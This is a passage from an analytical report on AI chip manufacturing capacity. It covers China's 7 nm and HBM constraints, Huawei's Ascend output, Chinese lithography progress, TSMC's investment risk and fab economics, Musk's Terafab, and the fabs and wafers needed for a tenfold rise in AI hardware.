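Memory would be a problem, though. At 60 dies per wafer and a 60% yield, 150,000 wafers a month would make about 65 million chips of the A100's size in a year. At 80 gigabytes per chip, they would need 5.2 billion gigabytes of HBM. The forecasts by Chiam and colleagues imply total HBM demand of about 4.4 billion gigabytes in 2026. AI firms could use the older fabs' full capacity only if memory makers more than doubled their HBM output, or if each chip had much less memory.

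### Patel's reply

Patel accepts that AI firms may become desperate enough to use 7 nm fabs, despite the higher cost and power use. But he thinks a count of operations greatly understates the gap, because a large model runs on many chips that constantly exchange data. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek, for example, served its model to users on groups of 160 GPUs. Data moves much more slowly once it leaves a chip:

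| Route | Approximate speed, terabytes per second |
|---|---|
| Within a chip | tens to hundreds |
| Between chips in a rack | 1 |
| Between racks | 0.1 |

A weaker chip handles a smaller share of the model's work, so more data has to travel over the slower links between chips. Processors sit idle while they wait for that data, and each transfer uses energy.

In Patel's comparison, Blackwell performs two to three times as many operations as Hopper, the generation before it. But he puts the difference at about 20 times when both run DeepSeek's model or Kimi K2.5, another Chinese model, at 100 tokens per second.

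This is good evidence that operation counts are a poor guide to real speed. It is weaker evidence against using older fabs, because TSMC made Hopper and Blackwell on the same family of processes. The improvement came mostly from packaging, memory and networking, and designers could use some of those advances with 7 nm chips. Patel agrees, giving the example of putting more dies in one package, but points out that leading-edge chips benefit from the same techniques. The gap is probably also smaller for work that can run more slowly than 100 tokens per second.

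### Huawei's Ascend 950 as a test

Huawei, unlike Nvidia, has built a modern accelerator on 7 nm. SMIC makes the chip, the Ascend 950, on N+3, a 7 nm-class process that uses only DUV machines. Epoch AI reports that the Ascend 950 has two logic dies of about 400 mm² each and performs 2,000 trillion four-bit operations per second. The table compares it with Nvidia's Rubin and B300, an improved Blackwell.

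| Accelerator | Trillion FP4 operations per second | Area of large logic dies, mm² | Trillion operations per mm² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950 | 2,000 | 800 | 2.5 |
| B300 | 13,500 | 1,700 | 7.9 |
| Rubin | 35,000 | 1,700 | 20.6 |

For the same area of silicon, Huawei gets about a third of the B300's computing power and an eighth of Rubin's. Transistor density explains only part of the gap with Rubin, since N3 fits about twice as many transistors per square millimetre as N+3. Nvidia's designs and higher power limits probably explain most of the rest. The interviewer's guess that 7 nm wafers would be about half as good as N3 wafers is right for density but too optimistic for the chips Huawei has made.

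Huawei tries to make up for weak chips by connecting more of them. Its executive Eric Xu said in 2025 that the company would build large systems using the process nodes "practically available to the Chinese mainland", according to Verdict. Huawei's CloudMatrix system links 384 chips, any of which can communicate with any other at full speed, compared with 72 in Nvidia's racks. Huawei's next system links up to 8,192 chips, but distant chips share connections, so performance depends on how well the software places related work on nearby chips.

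Epoch AI thinks that good software could narrow the gap but finds too little evidence from real workloads to say by how much. In one publicly known failure, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but went back to Nvidia, even after Huawei sent engineers to help. Huawei's immature software may have been a bigger obstacle than the chips or their connections.

### SMIC's capacity and yield

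Estimates of China's advanced chipmaking capacity differ by more than a factor of two. SemiAnalysis estimates that SMIC could process 45,000 wafers a month at 7 nm and below at the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. In February 2026 Nikkei put the whole country's output at fewer than 20,000 wafers a month, with a target of 100,000 within one to two years, according to TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026). The gap may be partly because a fab's output can be far below its capacity. A second firm, Hua Hong, should reach several thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026, according to heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*.

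Yields are low for large dies. Tom's Hardware reports that four out of five AI chips that SMIC makes for the Chinese designer Cambricon miss their targets, although Cambricon may be able to sell some of them as weaker products. Epoch AI illustrates the effect of size with a Huawei phone chip of 137 mm². If 70% of those chips work, the same density of defects would leave only 12% of 800 mm² dies working:

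Yield = 0.7^(area ÷ 137)

By this formula, 35% of the Ascend 950's 400 mm² dies would work, compared with 18% of the 665 mm² dies in the older Ascend 910C. The smaller dies would give Huawei about twice as much working silicon from each wafer.

Even at Cambricon's 20% yield, SMIC seems able to supply Huawei. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.07 million Ascend 950s and 430,000 910Cs in 2026, each with two logic dies. A wafer has room for about 140 of the 950's dies or 80 of the 910C's. If 20% of the dies and 80% of the finished packages work, Huawei needs about 14,000 wafers a month. SemiAnalysis estimates that Ascend chips would need at most 20,000. Chips for 40 million Huawei phones would take roughly another 10,000, so Nikkei's total looks somewhat low.

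### Huawei's output and Chinese HBM

Memory limits Huawei's accelerator production more than logic does. The table shows how Epoch AI expects the company to get memory for 1.5 million accelerators in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025.

| Accelerator | Memory | Units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | slower DRAM, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
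| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

Together these chips have the computing power of about 880,000 H100s, Nvidia's 2022 flagship. Nvidia's 2026 output equals 23 million H100s. Huawei makes a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, but their combined computing power is less than 4% of Nvidia's. The smuggling estimate is very uncertain because Epoch AI infers it from unexplained revenue at two distributors of Samsung memory.

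Huawei will probably use up its foreign stockpile this year. After that, it depends mainly on CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker, which had only 5,000 wafer starts a month for HBM at the end of 2025. SemiAnalysis expects 30,000 at the end of 2026 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. With Chinese HBM alone, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei would produce the equivalent of about one million H100s in 2028, or 1% of Nvidia's output. It splits the gap into two factors:

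| Year | Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM | Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte | Total gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 73 | 2.7 | about 200 |
| 2028 | 11 | 9 | about 100 |

By 2028, weaker chips would hold Huawei back almost as much as the memory shortage. In an optimistic case where China's HBM capacity grows 18-fold by the end of 2030, Huawei would make the equivalent of 12–18 million H100s that year, still less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects from Nvidia in 2028.

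Prices also suggest a severe memory shortage. China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026) reports that Huawei raised the price of the Ascend 950DT by 20% to 50% in two months, to more than $37,000. Epoch AI had assumed a price of $20,000, at which a dollar spent on the 950DT would buy almost a third as much computing power as a dollar spent on the B300. At the new price, it buys about a sixth as much.

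*HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) reports that a unit of HBM3E, the generation before HBM4, now costs about $4,000 on the black market, up from several hundred dollars a year ago. If a unit is one stack, the four stacks in a 950DT would cost about $16,000. Huawei has told some customers to find their own memory for its next flagship. The smugglers exploit a gap in the American export rules, which restrict packages based on the processor alone. They ship HBM on processors too weak to be restricted and remove it in China, which cracks many of the stacks. The report relies on anonymous sources and does not say how much HBM is smuggled.

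CXMT has to learn to stack dies at a good yield, and American rules restrict some of the etching and deposition tools that make the vertical connections between them. The lack of EUV machines does not explain CXMT's slow start, because Micron made HBM3E without them.

Huawei is also designing its own HBM with 4,096 data lines, twice as many as HBM4. Faisal (2026), in *Huawei Teases Custom HBM With Twice the Data Pins*, reports that Huawei will present the design at a conference in February 2027. The design will not relieve the shortage until a Chinese factory can make the memory in volume. Peddie (2026), in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, reports that in September 2026 Huawei moved up the launch of its next training chip by three quarters while admitting that supply could not keep up with demand.

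### Chinese lithography machines

China has working DUV machines in small numbers and EUV equipment only in laboratories.

| Equipment | What works now | Volume production |
|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV machine | chipmakers are testing the first units | 5 to 12 machines planned for 2026 |
| EUV light source | prototypes at 15 and about 100 watts | three to five years away for the 15-watt source |
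| Complete EUV machine | one prototype produces EUV light | no date, first chips officially due by 2028 |

#### DUV

The Standard's *China starts production of home grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools* (2026) reports that the state-owned company Aishengna has begun making immersion DUV machines. The company plans to make about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027. TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Backs China’s DUV Drive, with 12 Systems Targeted by End-2026* (2026) cites a Financial Times report of a target of 12 machines by the end of 2026 for Yuliangsheng, whose engineers Aishengna has taken on. The two reports may describe the same machines.

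Aishengna's machine can reportedly print 28 nm features in one exposure and make 7 nm-class chips with several. The Financial Times has compared an earlier Yuliangsheng version to a model that ASML introduced in 2008. No one has published the machine's speed or alignment accuracy, which matter most for multiple exposure. Some prototypes use foreign lenses and light sources, and Tom's Hardware reports that late deliveries of Japanese components have held back output in 2026. SMIC is testing the machines on simpler chips but still relies on ASML machines for production.

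Patel expects China to make DUV machines entirely from its own parts by 2030. He guesses that it could then produce around 100 a year, but calls this "a shot in the dark".

#### EUV

Engineers in Shenzhen completed a prototype EUV machine in early 2025, using some parts from old ASML machines. It produces EUV light but has made no working chips, and precise optics remain a major obstacle, according to StratNews Global's *China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ Targets Semiconductors*. The government wants it to produce chips by 2028. Tom's Hardware cites people close to the project who consider 2030 more realistic.

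Chinese EUV light sources are still much weaker than the 600-watt sources in ASML's machines. A group in Harbin has reached about 100 watts. A start-up in Shanghai showed a 15-watt source in October 2026, according to Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*. A wafer that needs 13.6 seconds of exposure at 600 watts would need nine minutes at 15 watts, even with mirrors as good as ASML's. A machine would therefore expose fewer than seven wafers an hour at 15 watts and about 43 at 100 watts.

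If China prints its first EUV chips between 2028 and 2030 and then needs five to seven years, as ASML did, it would reach mass production between 2033 and 2037. Learning from ASML's example may save Chinese engineers time, but they also have to replace many of its suppliers. Patel likewise expects China to have working EUV machines by 2030 but not to make many of them.

### Fast construction with restricted tools

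China took an average of 675 days to build a fab in the 2010s, so it could have many new buildings ready by 2029. It would struggle to equip them for advanced logic. Nikkei's sources mention a goal of adding 500,000 wafers of advanced capacity by 2030. Suppose that this is a monthly figure, that each wafer needs 40 immersion DUV exposures, and that a machine makes 150 an hour for 90% of the time:

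500,000 × 12 × 40 ÷ (150 × 8,760 × 0.9) = about 200 machines

Aishengna would need ten years to make that many at its planned rate for 2027, or two years at the rate Patel guesses for 2030. ASML makes about 130 immersion machines a year for the whole world, and Dutch export controls keep some of the better models out of China.

Building fabs quickly helps China more where it can get the tools to equip them. It can still import much of the equipment for memory and packaging, and its own suppliers are strongest outside lithography. Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese firms supplied over 40% of the etching and deposition equipment that the country's fabs bought in 2025, but only 18% of the lithography equipment, mostly for older chips and packaging. Epoch AI cites forecasts that CXMT will triple its DRAM capacity by 2030. But SMIC will probably be unable to make logic chips denser than the 5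 nm class before the end of the decade, however many fabs it builds.

All of China's existing 7 nm capacity also depends on foreign machines, specifically ASML's DUV machines. The MATCH Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in April 2026, would ban sales of immersion machines to five leading Chinese chipmakers, including SMIC and CXMT, and end servicing of the machines they already own. It was not yet law in August. Chinese fabs have prepared for such a ban by hiring independent engineers and buying spare parts on the grey market, but without ASML's support, their machines would probably break down more often and print less accurately.

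## How chipmakers decide how much to build

Outside China, chipmakers can buy the tools they need if they order early enough, so their output in 2029 and 2030 depends largely on how much money they commit now. In January 2026 Wei said he was "very nervous" about TSMC's plan to spend $52–56 billion that year. *TSMC Risk*, an essay in the technology newsletter Stratechery, quotes him warning that careless investment would be "a big disaster to TSMC". TSMC would bear most of the loss if it built a fab that nobody needed, whereas building too few would mostly hurt its customers.

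### What an idle fab costs

Accountants spread the cost of a fab over the years of its use, and the yearly charge is called depreciation. TSMC writes off its tools over about five years and its buildings over up to 20. If a $20 billion fab consists of $15 billion of tools and a $5 billion building, the charge for each of the first five years is:

15 ÷ 5 + 5 ÷ 20 = $3.25 billion

The charge stays the same however many wafers the fab makes. Suppose the fab can start 25,000 wafers a month, sells each for $20,000 and spends $3,000 per wafer on materials and other costs that stop when production stops.

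| | Full use | Half use |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers per year | 300,000 | 150,000 |
| Depreciation per wafer | $10,800 | $21,700 |
| Total cost per wafer | $13,800 | $24,700 |
| Yearly sales | $6 billion | $3 billion |
| Yearly result | $1.85 billion profit | $0.7 billion loss |

The fab in this example breaks even at 64% of capacity. A real slump would hurt more, because prices usually fall and the firm still has to pay its staff. TSMC's gross margin, about 66%, is much higher than the example's, partly because many of its older fabs have tools it has already written off.

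Slumps of this size have happened before. TSMC's revenue fell by about a quarter in 2001, after the dot-com boom, and its fabs ran at less than half capacity for part of that year. In the most recent downturn, memory makers lost money and TSMC's revenue fell by 9% in 2023.

A fab also takes years to recover its cost. At full use, the example fab brings in $5.1 billion a year after materials, so it needs almost four years of full output to recover $20 billion. If TSMC approved it in December 2026, production would start in early 2030 on the 39-month sample schedule, and with an 18-month ramp the fab would not pay for itself until late 2034. TSMC therefore has to judge AI demand eight years ahead, while a company planning a data centre only needs to look two or three years ahead.

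To see how sure TSMC would have to be, suppose that the fab will either run full or stand empty. It then earns $1.85 billion a year or loses $3.25 billion. Building it pays only if the chance of filling it is at least:

3.25 ÷ (1.85 + 3.25) = 64%

This counts only the first five years. Later years are more profitable, but investors also expect a return while they wait. With ten years of sales and a required return of 10% a year, the threshold is a little over 70%.

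AI firms would accept much worse odds of the fab being full. At 55,000 N3 wafers per gigawatt, its yearly output could supply about 5.5 gigawatts of Rubin systems, which cost around $270 billion at Patel's price of $50 billion per gigawatt. TSMC receives $6 billion for the wafers, about 2% of that. A cloud company that expects to profit from those systems would be happy for TSMC to build a fab with only an even chance of being full.

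### How forecasts shrink along the supply chain

Companies all along the chain, from AI labs to toolmakers, share the caution that Patel describes among ASML's suppliers. This example uses invented percentages to illustrate their real reasons.

| Company | Why it plans for less | Gigawatts planned |
|---|---|---|
| AI lab | – | 10 |
| Chip designer | doubts that the lab can raise all the money | 8 |
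| Foundry | doubts that the designer will win all the sales it expects | 6 |
| Toolmaker | remembers earlier orders that customers cancelled | 5.4 |

Each cut may be sensible by itself, but several companies can cut for the same risk. If the lab's finances were the only real risk, the right number would be 8 gigawatts, and the toolmaker would prepare for a third less than that.

Wei has good reason to discount what customers tell him about demand. On TSMC's July call, he said he believed every customer told him the truth, but added, "You put all the truth together, it's not a truth." If three chip designers each expect to win half of a 20-gigawatt market, they will ask for a total of 30 gigawatts. A foundry that built enough for all three would leave a third of its new capacity idle.

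TSMC's own forecasts have also been too low. At a trade show on 2 September 2026, Cliff Hou, a TSMC senior vice president who also heads Taiwan's chip industry association, described how the company had underestimated the equipment it would have to buy in 2026 to satisfy customers. According to Newtalk's *台積電：AI需求成長迅猛是30年未見 全球20座廠同時推進* (2026), TSMC raised its end-of-2025 estimate to 1.5 times the original figure after one quarter and to 1.9 times by July.

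TSMC raised its 2026 budget by only about 15% over the same period, from a midpoint of $54 billion to $62 billion. One likely reason is that toolmakers could not deliver more equipment in time. In June, Wei said that equipment for advanced chips was scarce and that its makers blamed component shortages (Wang, 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*).

### Did TSMC's caution cause the shortage?

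TSMC's capital spending, the money it puts into buildings and equipment, fell in 2023 and again in 2024, just as the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 set off a surge of investment by cloud companies. Stratechery argues that, because a fab takes years to build, this restraint produced today's shortage and made TSMC a brake on the whole AI industry. It calls TSMC's behaviour "extremely rational" but says the company has passed its risk on to the cloud companies, which lose revenue when they cannot get chips.

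TSMC's accounts confirm the drop in spending. The 2026 row uses the company's latest forecasts.

| Year | Capital spending, $ billion | Revenue, $ billion | Spending as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 36 | 76 | 48% |
| 2023 | 30 | 69 | 44% |
| 2024 | 30 | 90 | 33% |
| 2025 | 41 | 122 | 33% |
| 2026 | 60–64 | 176 | about 35% |

If TSMC had kept investing 48% of its revenue in 2023 and 2024, it would have spent about $16 billion more, not quite enough for one $20 billion fab. To make a large difference, it would have had to spend as if it already expected the AI boom. If its spending had grown by 37% in each of those two years, as it did in 2025, the extra $58 billion would have paid for almost three such fabs. They could have made over 70,000 wafers a month, more than half of N3 capacity at the end of 2025.

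But TSMC would then have spent 72% of its revenue in 2023, when its sales were falling. In October 2022, a month before ChatGPT appeared, it had cut its 2022 budget from at least $40 billion to about $36 billion because orders for phone and PC chips were weakening, and few people at the time would have called that a mistake. It also put off an N7 fab planned for Kaohsiung and later used the site for N2.

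The essay's criticism of TSMC's fabs is also too harsh for the years before 2026. Packaging and then HBM were the main limits on accelerators in 2024 and 2025, so extra logic wafers would have helped little. The criticism is fairer from 2026, when N3 became scarce, because a fab approved in early 2023 could have been producing by then.

### TSMC's reply and its building programme

Wei says TSMC checks whether demand is real and then builds as fast as it can. Cloud companies told him in January that they had arranged their power supply years earlier and that TSMC's silicon was the bottleneck. By July, TSMC was checking the buildings, locations and racks of AI data centres to make sure its chips would not end up in storage. According to 张, Wei said in October that TSMC had sent its own teams to inspect construction and power at American sites.

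TSMC has increased its spending as it has grown more confident. In April it expected its 2026 capital spending to reach the top of its $52–56 billion range, and in July it raised the range to $60–64 billion. Van Gerven (2026), in *TSMC raises 2026 capex to as much as $64B*, writes that management attributed the increase to long-term commitments from customers. In October TSMC raised its forecast of 2026 sales growth to 44% but kept the same budget, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026).

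TSMC has given no spending figure for 2027, saying only that it will spend significantly more from 2026 to 2028 than the roughly $101 billion it spent in the previous three years. Goldman Sachs forecasts $85 billion for 2027 and UBS forecasts $90 billion, while the average forecast in a Bloomberg survey was $75 billion. If TSMC spent $75 billion in both 2027 and 2028, its total for 2026 to 2028 would be $212 billion, about twice the previous three-year total.

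TSMC is also showing confidence by building four more N3 fabs in Taiwan, Arizona and Japan, although it normally stops adding capacity to a node once it has reached its target. In July it added $100 billion to its plans for Arizona, bringing the total there to $265 billion. Wei said the money would pay for at least four more fabs and packaging plants but gave no dates, because the schedule depends on the market. Such an announcement commits TSMC to much less than an order for tools does.

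Reports give different figures, from 18 to 25, for how many fabs TSMC is building at once. The best-supported number is just under 20. Hou and Wei both counted 13 in Taiwan and five or six abroad, for a total of 18 or 19. 张's article gives nearly 25 projects in its summary, but in its transcript of the call, Wei says nearly 20. The total includes packaging plants, and TSMC plans to build the 13 in Taiwan over several years, so work may not have started on all of them. Hou said TSMC used to build four or five at a time.

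Hou said that even this programme does not satisfy demand. He blamed a severe shortage of construction workers in Taiwan and the United States, and urged TSMC's suppliers to expand faster (도, *AI칩 수요폭발 이정도였나…TSMC "공장 20개 짓는데도 턱없이 부족"*, 2026). In June, Wei had said that TSMC's biggest shortage was talent and that he also worried about water (AsiaOne, *TSMC boss frets about shortages of talent, water in Taiwan*, 2026).

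Money does not seem to hold TSMC back. In the third quarter of 2026, its operations brought in about $29 billion in cash, and it spent $13.8 billion on buildings and equipment. It ended the quarter with $126 billion in cash and securities, enough to pay for several more fabs at once. Its willingness to take the risk of expanding matters more, as does the supply of workers and tools.

### Moving the risk to customers and governments

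AI firms have more to gain from an extra fab than TSMC does, so they could take on part of the risk. The table uses the example fab to show how much various arrangements would help. The last column shows how high the chance of filling the fab must be for TSMC to break even over the first five years.

| Arrangement | Yearly profit if full, $ billion | Yearly loss if empty, $ billion | Chance needed |
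|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 1.85 | 3.25 | 64% |
| Wafer price 25% higher | 3.35 | 3.25 | 49% |
| Tax credit for 35% of the cost | 2.99 | 2.11 | 41% |
| Customers pay for half the wafers even if they take none | 1.85 | 0.25 | 12% |

#### Higher prices

A 25% price increase would add $5,000 per wafer, or about $800 per Rubin, which is small for a product that sells for tens of thousands of dollars. Because Wei prefers moderate increases, TSMC earns less from each extra fab and has less reason to risk building one.

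#### Prepayments and long contracts

A binding purchase contract works best in the example because it pays TSMC if demand collapses, which is the outcome TSMC fears. The customers' risk is also modest, since they would then pay $3 billion a year for unused wafers, compared with the $270 billion they would have spent on finished systems.

Memory makers such as Micron already have such contracts, backed by cash deposits, and Nvidia is financing new capacity for substrates, packaging and testing. TSMC took prepayments during the 2021 chip shortage but has not published the terms of its current commitments. These could be cash deposits or little more than forecasts, and deposits would protect TSMC much better if orders fell.

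A contract also protects the chipmaker only if the customer can pay. An AI lab that depends on new investment may be unable to pay during the same slump that leaves the fab empty. Cash in advance or a guarantee from a large cloud company avoids this problem. Asked in July whether TSMC would invest in the firms that buy its customers' chips, as some of those customers do, Wei said it had made no such arrangements.

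#### Subsidies

Governments can lower the cost of a fab, but they rarely provide customers for its chips. The CHIPS Act created a tax credit for American fabs, and a 2025 law raised it from 25% to 35% of the investment. As passed, that law covers only fabs whose construction begins by the end of 2026, which may help explain why TSMC broke ground on its fifth Arizona fab in December.

Higher costs offset part of the benefit. If the building cost twice as much in the United States, the chance needed in the example would rise from 41% to 45%. American fabs also cost more to run. TSMC expects its overseas fabs to reduce its gross margin by three to four percentage points over the next several years.

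Intel is the clearest example of the limits of subsidies. It postponed its Ohio fabs until customers appeared, despite being awarded billions of dollars under the US CHIPS Act. Samsung had also blamed missing subsidies for its delay in Taylor, but it equipped the fab after Tesla signed a large contract. The two cases suggest that a large order does more than a grant to get a fab finished, although Samsung also had its subsidy by then.

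### Rival foundries

Stratechery's proposed remedy is competition. If TSMC feared losing customers to Intel or Samsung, it would invest more, and the rivals' own fabs would add to total capacity. But each customer would rather let someone else go first, because a chip designer that moves to a new foundry spends years adapting its product and risks a late or inferior chip, while the whole industry benefits from a stronger rival.

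Wei's remarks suggest that competition affects TSMC's plans. He said in July that TSMC always considers its competitors when it plans capacity, and in October that it did not intend to leave business to others. TSMC has increased its spending while American firms have been talking to both rivals. But demand rose sharply over the same period and could explain the higher spending by itself.

Rivals would add less capacity in the next few years than the essay suggests, because all leading-edge foundries buy EUV machines from ASML, which has almost none left to sell for 2027. If Intel or Samsung bought more, TSMC or the memory makers would get fewer. Competition can raise total global output later if the additional orders lead ASML and its suppliers to expand.

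### Terafab

Elon Musk wants to avoid the foundries' caution by building his own fabs. Terafab, a project of his companies SpaceX and Tesla, would make, package and test logic and memory chips on one site. The chips would go into cars, humanoid robots and data centres in space.

On 6 August 2026, the governor of Texas announced that SpaceX would build Terafab in Grimes County, northwest of Houston (Zhang, 2026, *TSMC Weighs Texas Expansion, Confirms Talks With Musk's Terafab*). The first phase will create 3,000 jobs and cost more than $16.8 billion. Texas has offered a $30 million grant, less than 0.2% of that cost, so Musk's companies would bear nearly all the risk. The plans call for an eventual 100 million square feet (9.3 million square metres) of manufacturing space (Tom's Hardware, *Elon Musk's massive Terafab chip-making facility starts to take shape*). That is more than 200 times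 the cleanroom area of the large fab in Exyte's example.

The first budget is tiny compared with Musk's goal of a million wafers a month. At $20 billion for every 25,000 wafers a month, the goal would cost $800 billion:

1,000,000 ÷ 25,000 × 20 = 800

The money for the first phase would pay for capacity of about 21,000 wafers a month, or 2% of the goal, and less if it also has to cover memory and packaging. Even this money may not be fully committed. According to a SpaceX filing with the US securities regulator, cited by Zhang, SpaceX and Tesla have agreed only on a general framework and still have to negotiate specific projects, dates and spending.

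Musk also needs a manufacturing process, which would take a new firm many years to develop. Intel joined Terafab in April. HardverFokusz.hu, a small Hungarian site, reports in *Az Intel és Elon Musk közös Terafabot épít* (2026) that Terafab will license Intel's 14A process, while Musk's team builds and runs the plant. It adds that Terafab has reportedly begun to order tools from ASML, Lam Research, KLA and Tokyo Electron. 박 (2026) reports in *TSMC 회장 "테라팹 운영은 우리가"…머스크에 선긋기* that Musk plans to start with standard machines, modify them to work faster and design his own where the standard ones limit output.

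TSMC might use part of the Terafab site. *TSMC breaks silence on Musk's Terafab* (Chen, 2026) reports that TSMC publicly acknowledged talks with Terafab for the first time on 15 October. A deal could suit both sides, since Musk's companies would pay for buildings that TSMC would otherwise have to finance. But they disagree about control. Musk said on 7 October that his companies would build and operate Terafab and that TSMC could sublease some of the space. Wei replied a week later that any fab in which TSMC took part "has to be run by TSMC". 박 reports an industry view that chipmakers fear losing their know-how to a customer who could become a competitor, though Wei did not mention this.

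Terafab can't relieve the current shortage. If construction began in January 2027 and took as long as the average American fab of the 2010s, the first wafers would appear in mid-2029. TSMC's first Arizona fab would be a better guide for volume production. It took three and a half years, and the same pace would put Terafab's volume production in mid-2030. TSMC had far more experience when it began in Arizona than Musk's companies have now.

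### The fall in AI shares

AI shares fell sharply in autumn 2026. On 15 October, the day of TSMC's results, Focus Taiwan reported that Taiwan's main share index had suffered its sixth-largest daily loss in points, led by technology stocks. An analyst on TSMC's call that day listed recent funding problems among the possible constraints on AI demand, according to 张.

A fall in share prices should have little direct effect on TSMC, because the company can pay for its fabs from its own earnings. The indirect effect could be larger, because many AI labs need investors' money to pay for computing power, and cloud companies may have to defend their spending to worried shareholders. If TSMC lowered its estimate of the chance of filling the example fab from 75% to 60%, the estimate would be below the 64% threshold, even if no customer had cancelled an order. Firm contracts and prepayments therefore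 become more valuable when share prices fall, but the weaker AI firms also find it harder to offer them.

TSMC has not yet shown any sign of cutting back. It confirmed its budget in mid-October, before the fall was over, so that decision is weak evidence. In December it still broke ground on its fifth Arizona fab, but starting the foundations commits only a small part of the fab's cost. Tool orders for 2028 and 2029 would be better evidence, but TSMC does not publish them. The next clear sign will probably be the 2027 budget, which it usually announces in January.

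A cut in that budget would have little effect on AI chip output in 2027, since the wafers for those chips will come from fabs that already exist or are nearly ready. It would mostly reduce output from 2029 onwards. Wei said in July that he expected strong demand until 2029 or 2030 but could not rule out a dip before then. If TSMC cut its spending during a short dip, it would have too few fabs when demand recovered, as happened after 2022.

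## What a tenfold increase in production would take

TSMC's current programme of nearly 20 fabs and packaging plants would fall far short of a tenfold rise in AI hardware production. Producing ten times as many gigawatts of AI hardware as in 2026 would take another 38 to 56 large fabs, and ASML would probably need until the end of 2031 to make enough EUV machines. Ten times as much computing power could arrive sooner, around 2029, because each new generation of chips does more work per watt.

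### Better chips and more chips

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, Epoch AI found in October 2026. At that rate, it would take two and a half years to grow tenfold:

log 10 ÷ log 2.5 = 2.5

Growth was about sixfold in 2023, when Nvidia's H100 first sold in large numbers. It may have slowed further since 2024, but the change is not statistically significant and could be a lull before Rubin. Nvidia had recorded no Rubin sales by the end of July. Epoch AI's older figure of 3.3 times a year measures growth in the total stock of computing power since 2022, so it includes the 2023 surge.

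Some of this growth comes from better chips. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, chip performance has grown by a factor of about 1.6 a year since 2015, and the energy efficiency of leading chips by about 1.4. Dividing 2.5 by the first rate gives the yearly growth in the number of chips, and dividing it by the second gives the yearly growth in gigawatts.

| Measure of output | Growth per year | Years to grow tenfold |
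|---|---|---|
| Computing power | 2.5 times | 2.5 |
| Gigawatts | 1.8 times | 4 |
| Number of chips | 1.6 times | 5 |

BOND's *Trends in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) quotes the same split for the world's leading AI supercomputers, where the number of chips and the speed of each chip both grew by a factor of 1.6 per year. The split can differ over short periods. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that shipments of Google's TPUs rose by about 65% in the third quarter of 2026, to roughly 800,000, while their total computing power doubled, so computing power per chip grew by a factor of only 1.2.

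The number of chips also understates how much more silicon fabs have to make, because packages are getting larger. A Blackwell package has two large dies, up from one in the H100. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, estimated that computing power per area of silicon grows 1.35-fold a year. If total computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, the area of silicon has to grow about 1.85-fold a year, which would be a tenfold increase in less than four years.

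Better chips may contribute less in future. Part of the past gain came from shortening the numbers used in arithmetic from 32 bits to eight or four, and Epoch AI sees little room to shorten them further. But counting operations leaves out improvements in memory and in the links between chips. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing power grew 2.6-fold.

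A single AI company can grow faster than world production by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled each year through 2025, while the world's stock tripled in 2025. If Anthropic and OpenAI together had 20% of the stock and kept quadrupling their computing power each year while the stock tripled, they would have about 80% within five years. After that, they could grow only about as fast as the fabs allow.

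### How much the world makes now

A reasonable round figure for production in 2026 is 20 gigawatts of AI chips. It fits three rough estimates, each with a different weakness:

- **N3 wafers.** AI firms are getting about 1.1 million N3 wafers in 2026, enough for 20 gigawatts of Rubin systems at 55,000 wafers each. This leaves out accelerators made on N5 but includes wafers that will ship as finished chips only in 2027.
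- **Power ratings.** Epoch AI estimates that running all the AI chips sold through 2025 would take about 30 gigawatts. It multiplies the chips' own power by 2.5 to cover servers, cooling and other equipment. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* puts the total at roughly twice the chips' power, which would make it 24 gigawatts. The growth rates above then imply sales of 23 to 29 gigawatts in 2026, or 18 to 23 if cooling and power losses take a fifth.
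- **Data centres.** Patel expected the United States to add about 20 gigawatts of capacity in 2026. Epoch AI finds that 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up there. The world total would be 28 gigawatts, or about 22 without cooling and power losses.

Ten times this output is 200 gigawatts a year. If all of it were Rubin systems, the number of accelerators would rise much less than tenfold, but their combined computing power would rise much more than tenfold.

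| Measure | 2026 | 200 gigawatts of Rubin systems | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gigawatts | 20 | 200 | 10 times |
| Accelerators | about 15 million | about 70 million | 5 times |
| Computing power, in H100s | about 33 million | about 610 million | 18 times |

The 15 million accelerators are roughly what memory and packaging seem to allow in 2026. Most of them draw much less power than a Rubin. Voronoi's *Ranked* puts the output of the five largest designers in the last quarter of 2025 at the equivalent of about 4.5 million H100s. The estimate of computing power for 2026 starts from that figure and applies growth of 2.5 times a year. A Rubin should equal almost nine H100s if it performs half as many 8-bit operations as 4-bit ones.

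Ten times the computing power of 2026 would therefore need only about 110 gigawatts of Rubin chips, and less with later chips. Gigawatts are a better measure than computing power of how many factories the world needs, because Patel estimates the number of wafers needed per gigawatt.

### Wafers, fabs and workers for 200 gigawatts

Patel's wafer counts for Rubin, multiplied by 200, give the following totals. The packaging row assumes 12 to 16 accelerators per CoWoS wafer.

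| Input | Needed per month | Capacity per month in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| N3-class wafers | 920,000 | 160,000–175,000 |
| N5 wafers | 100,000 | about 150,000 |
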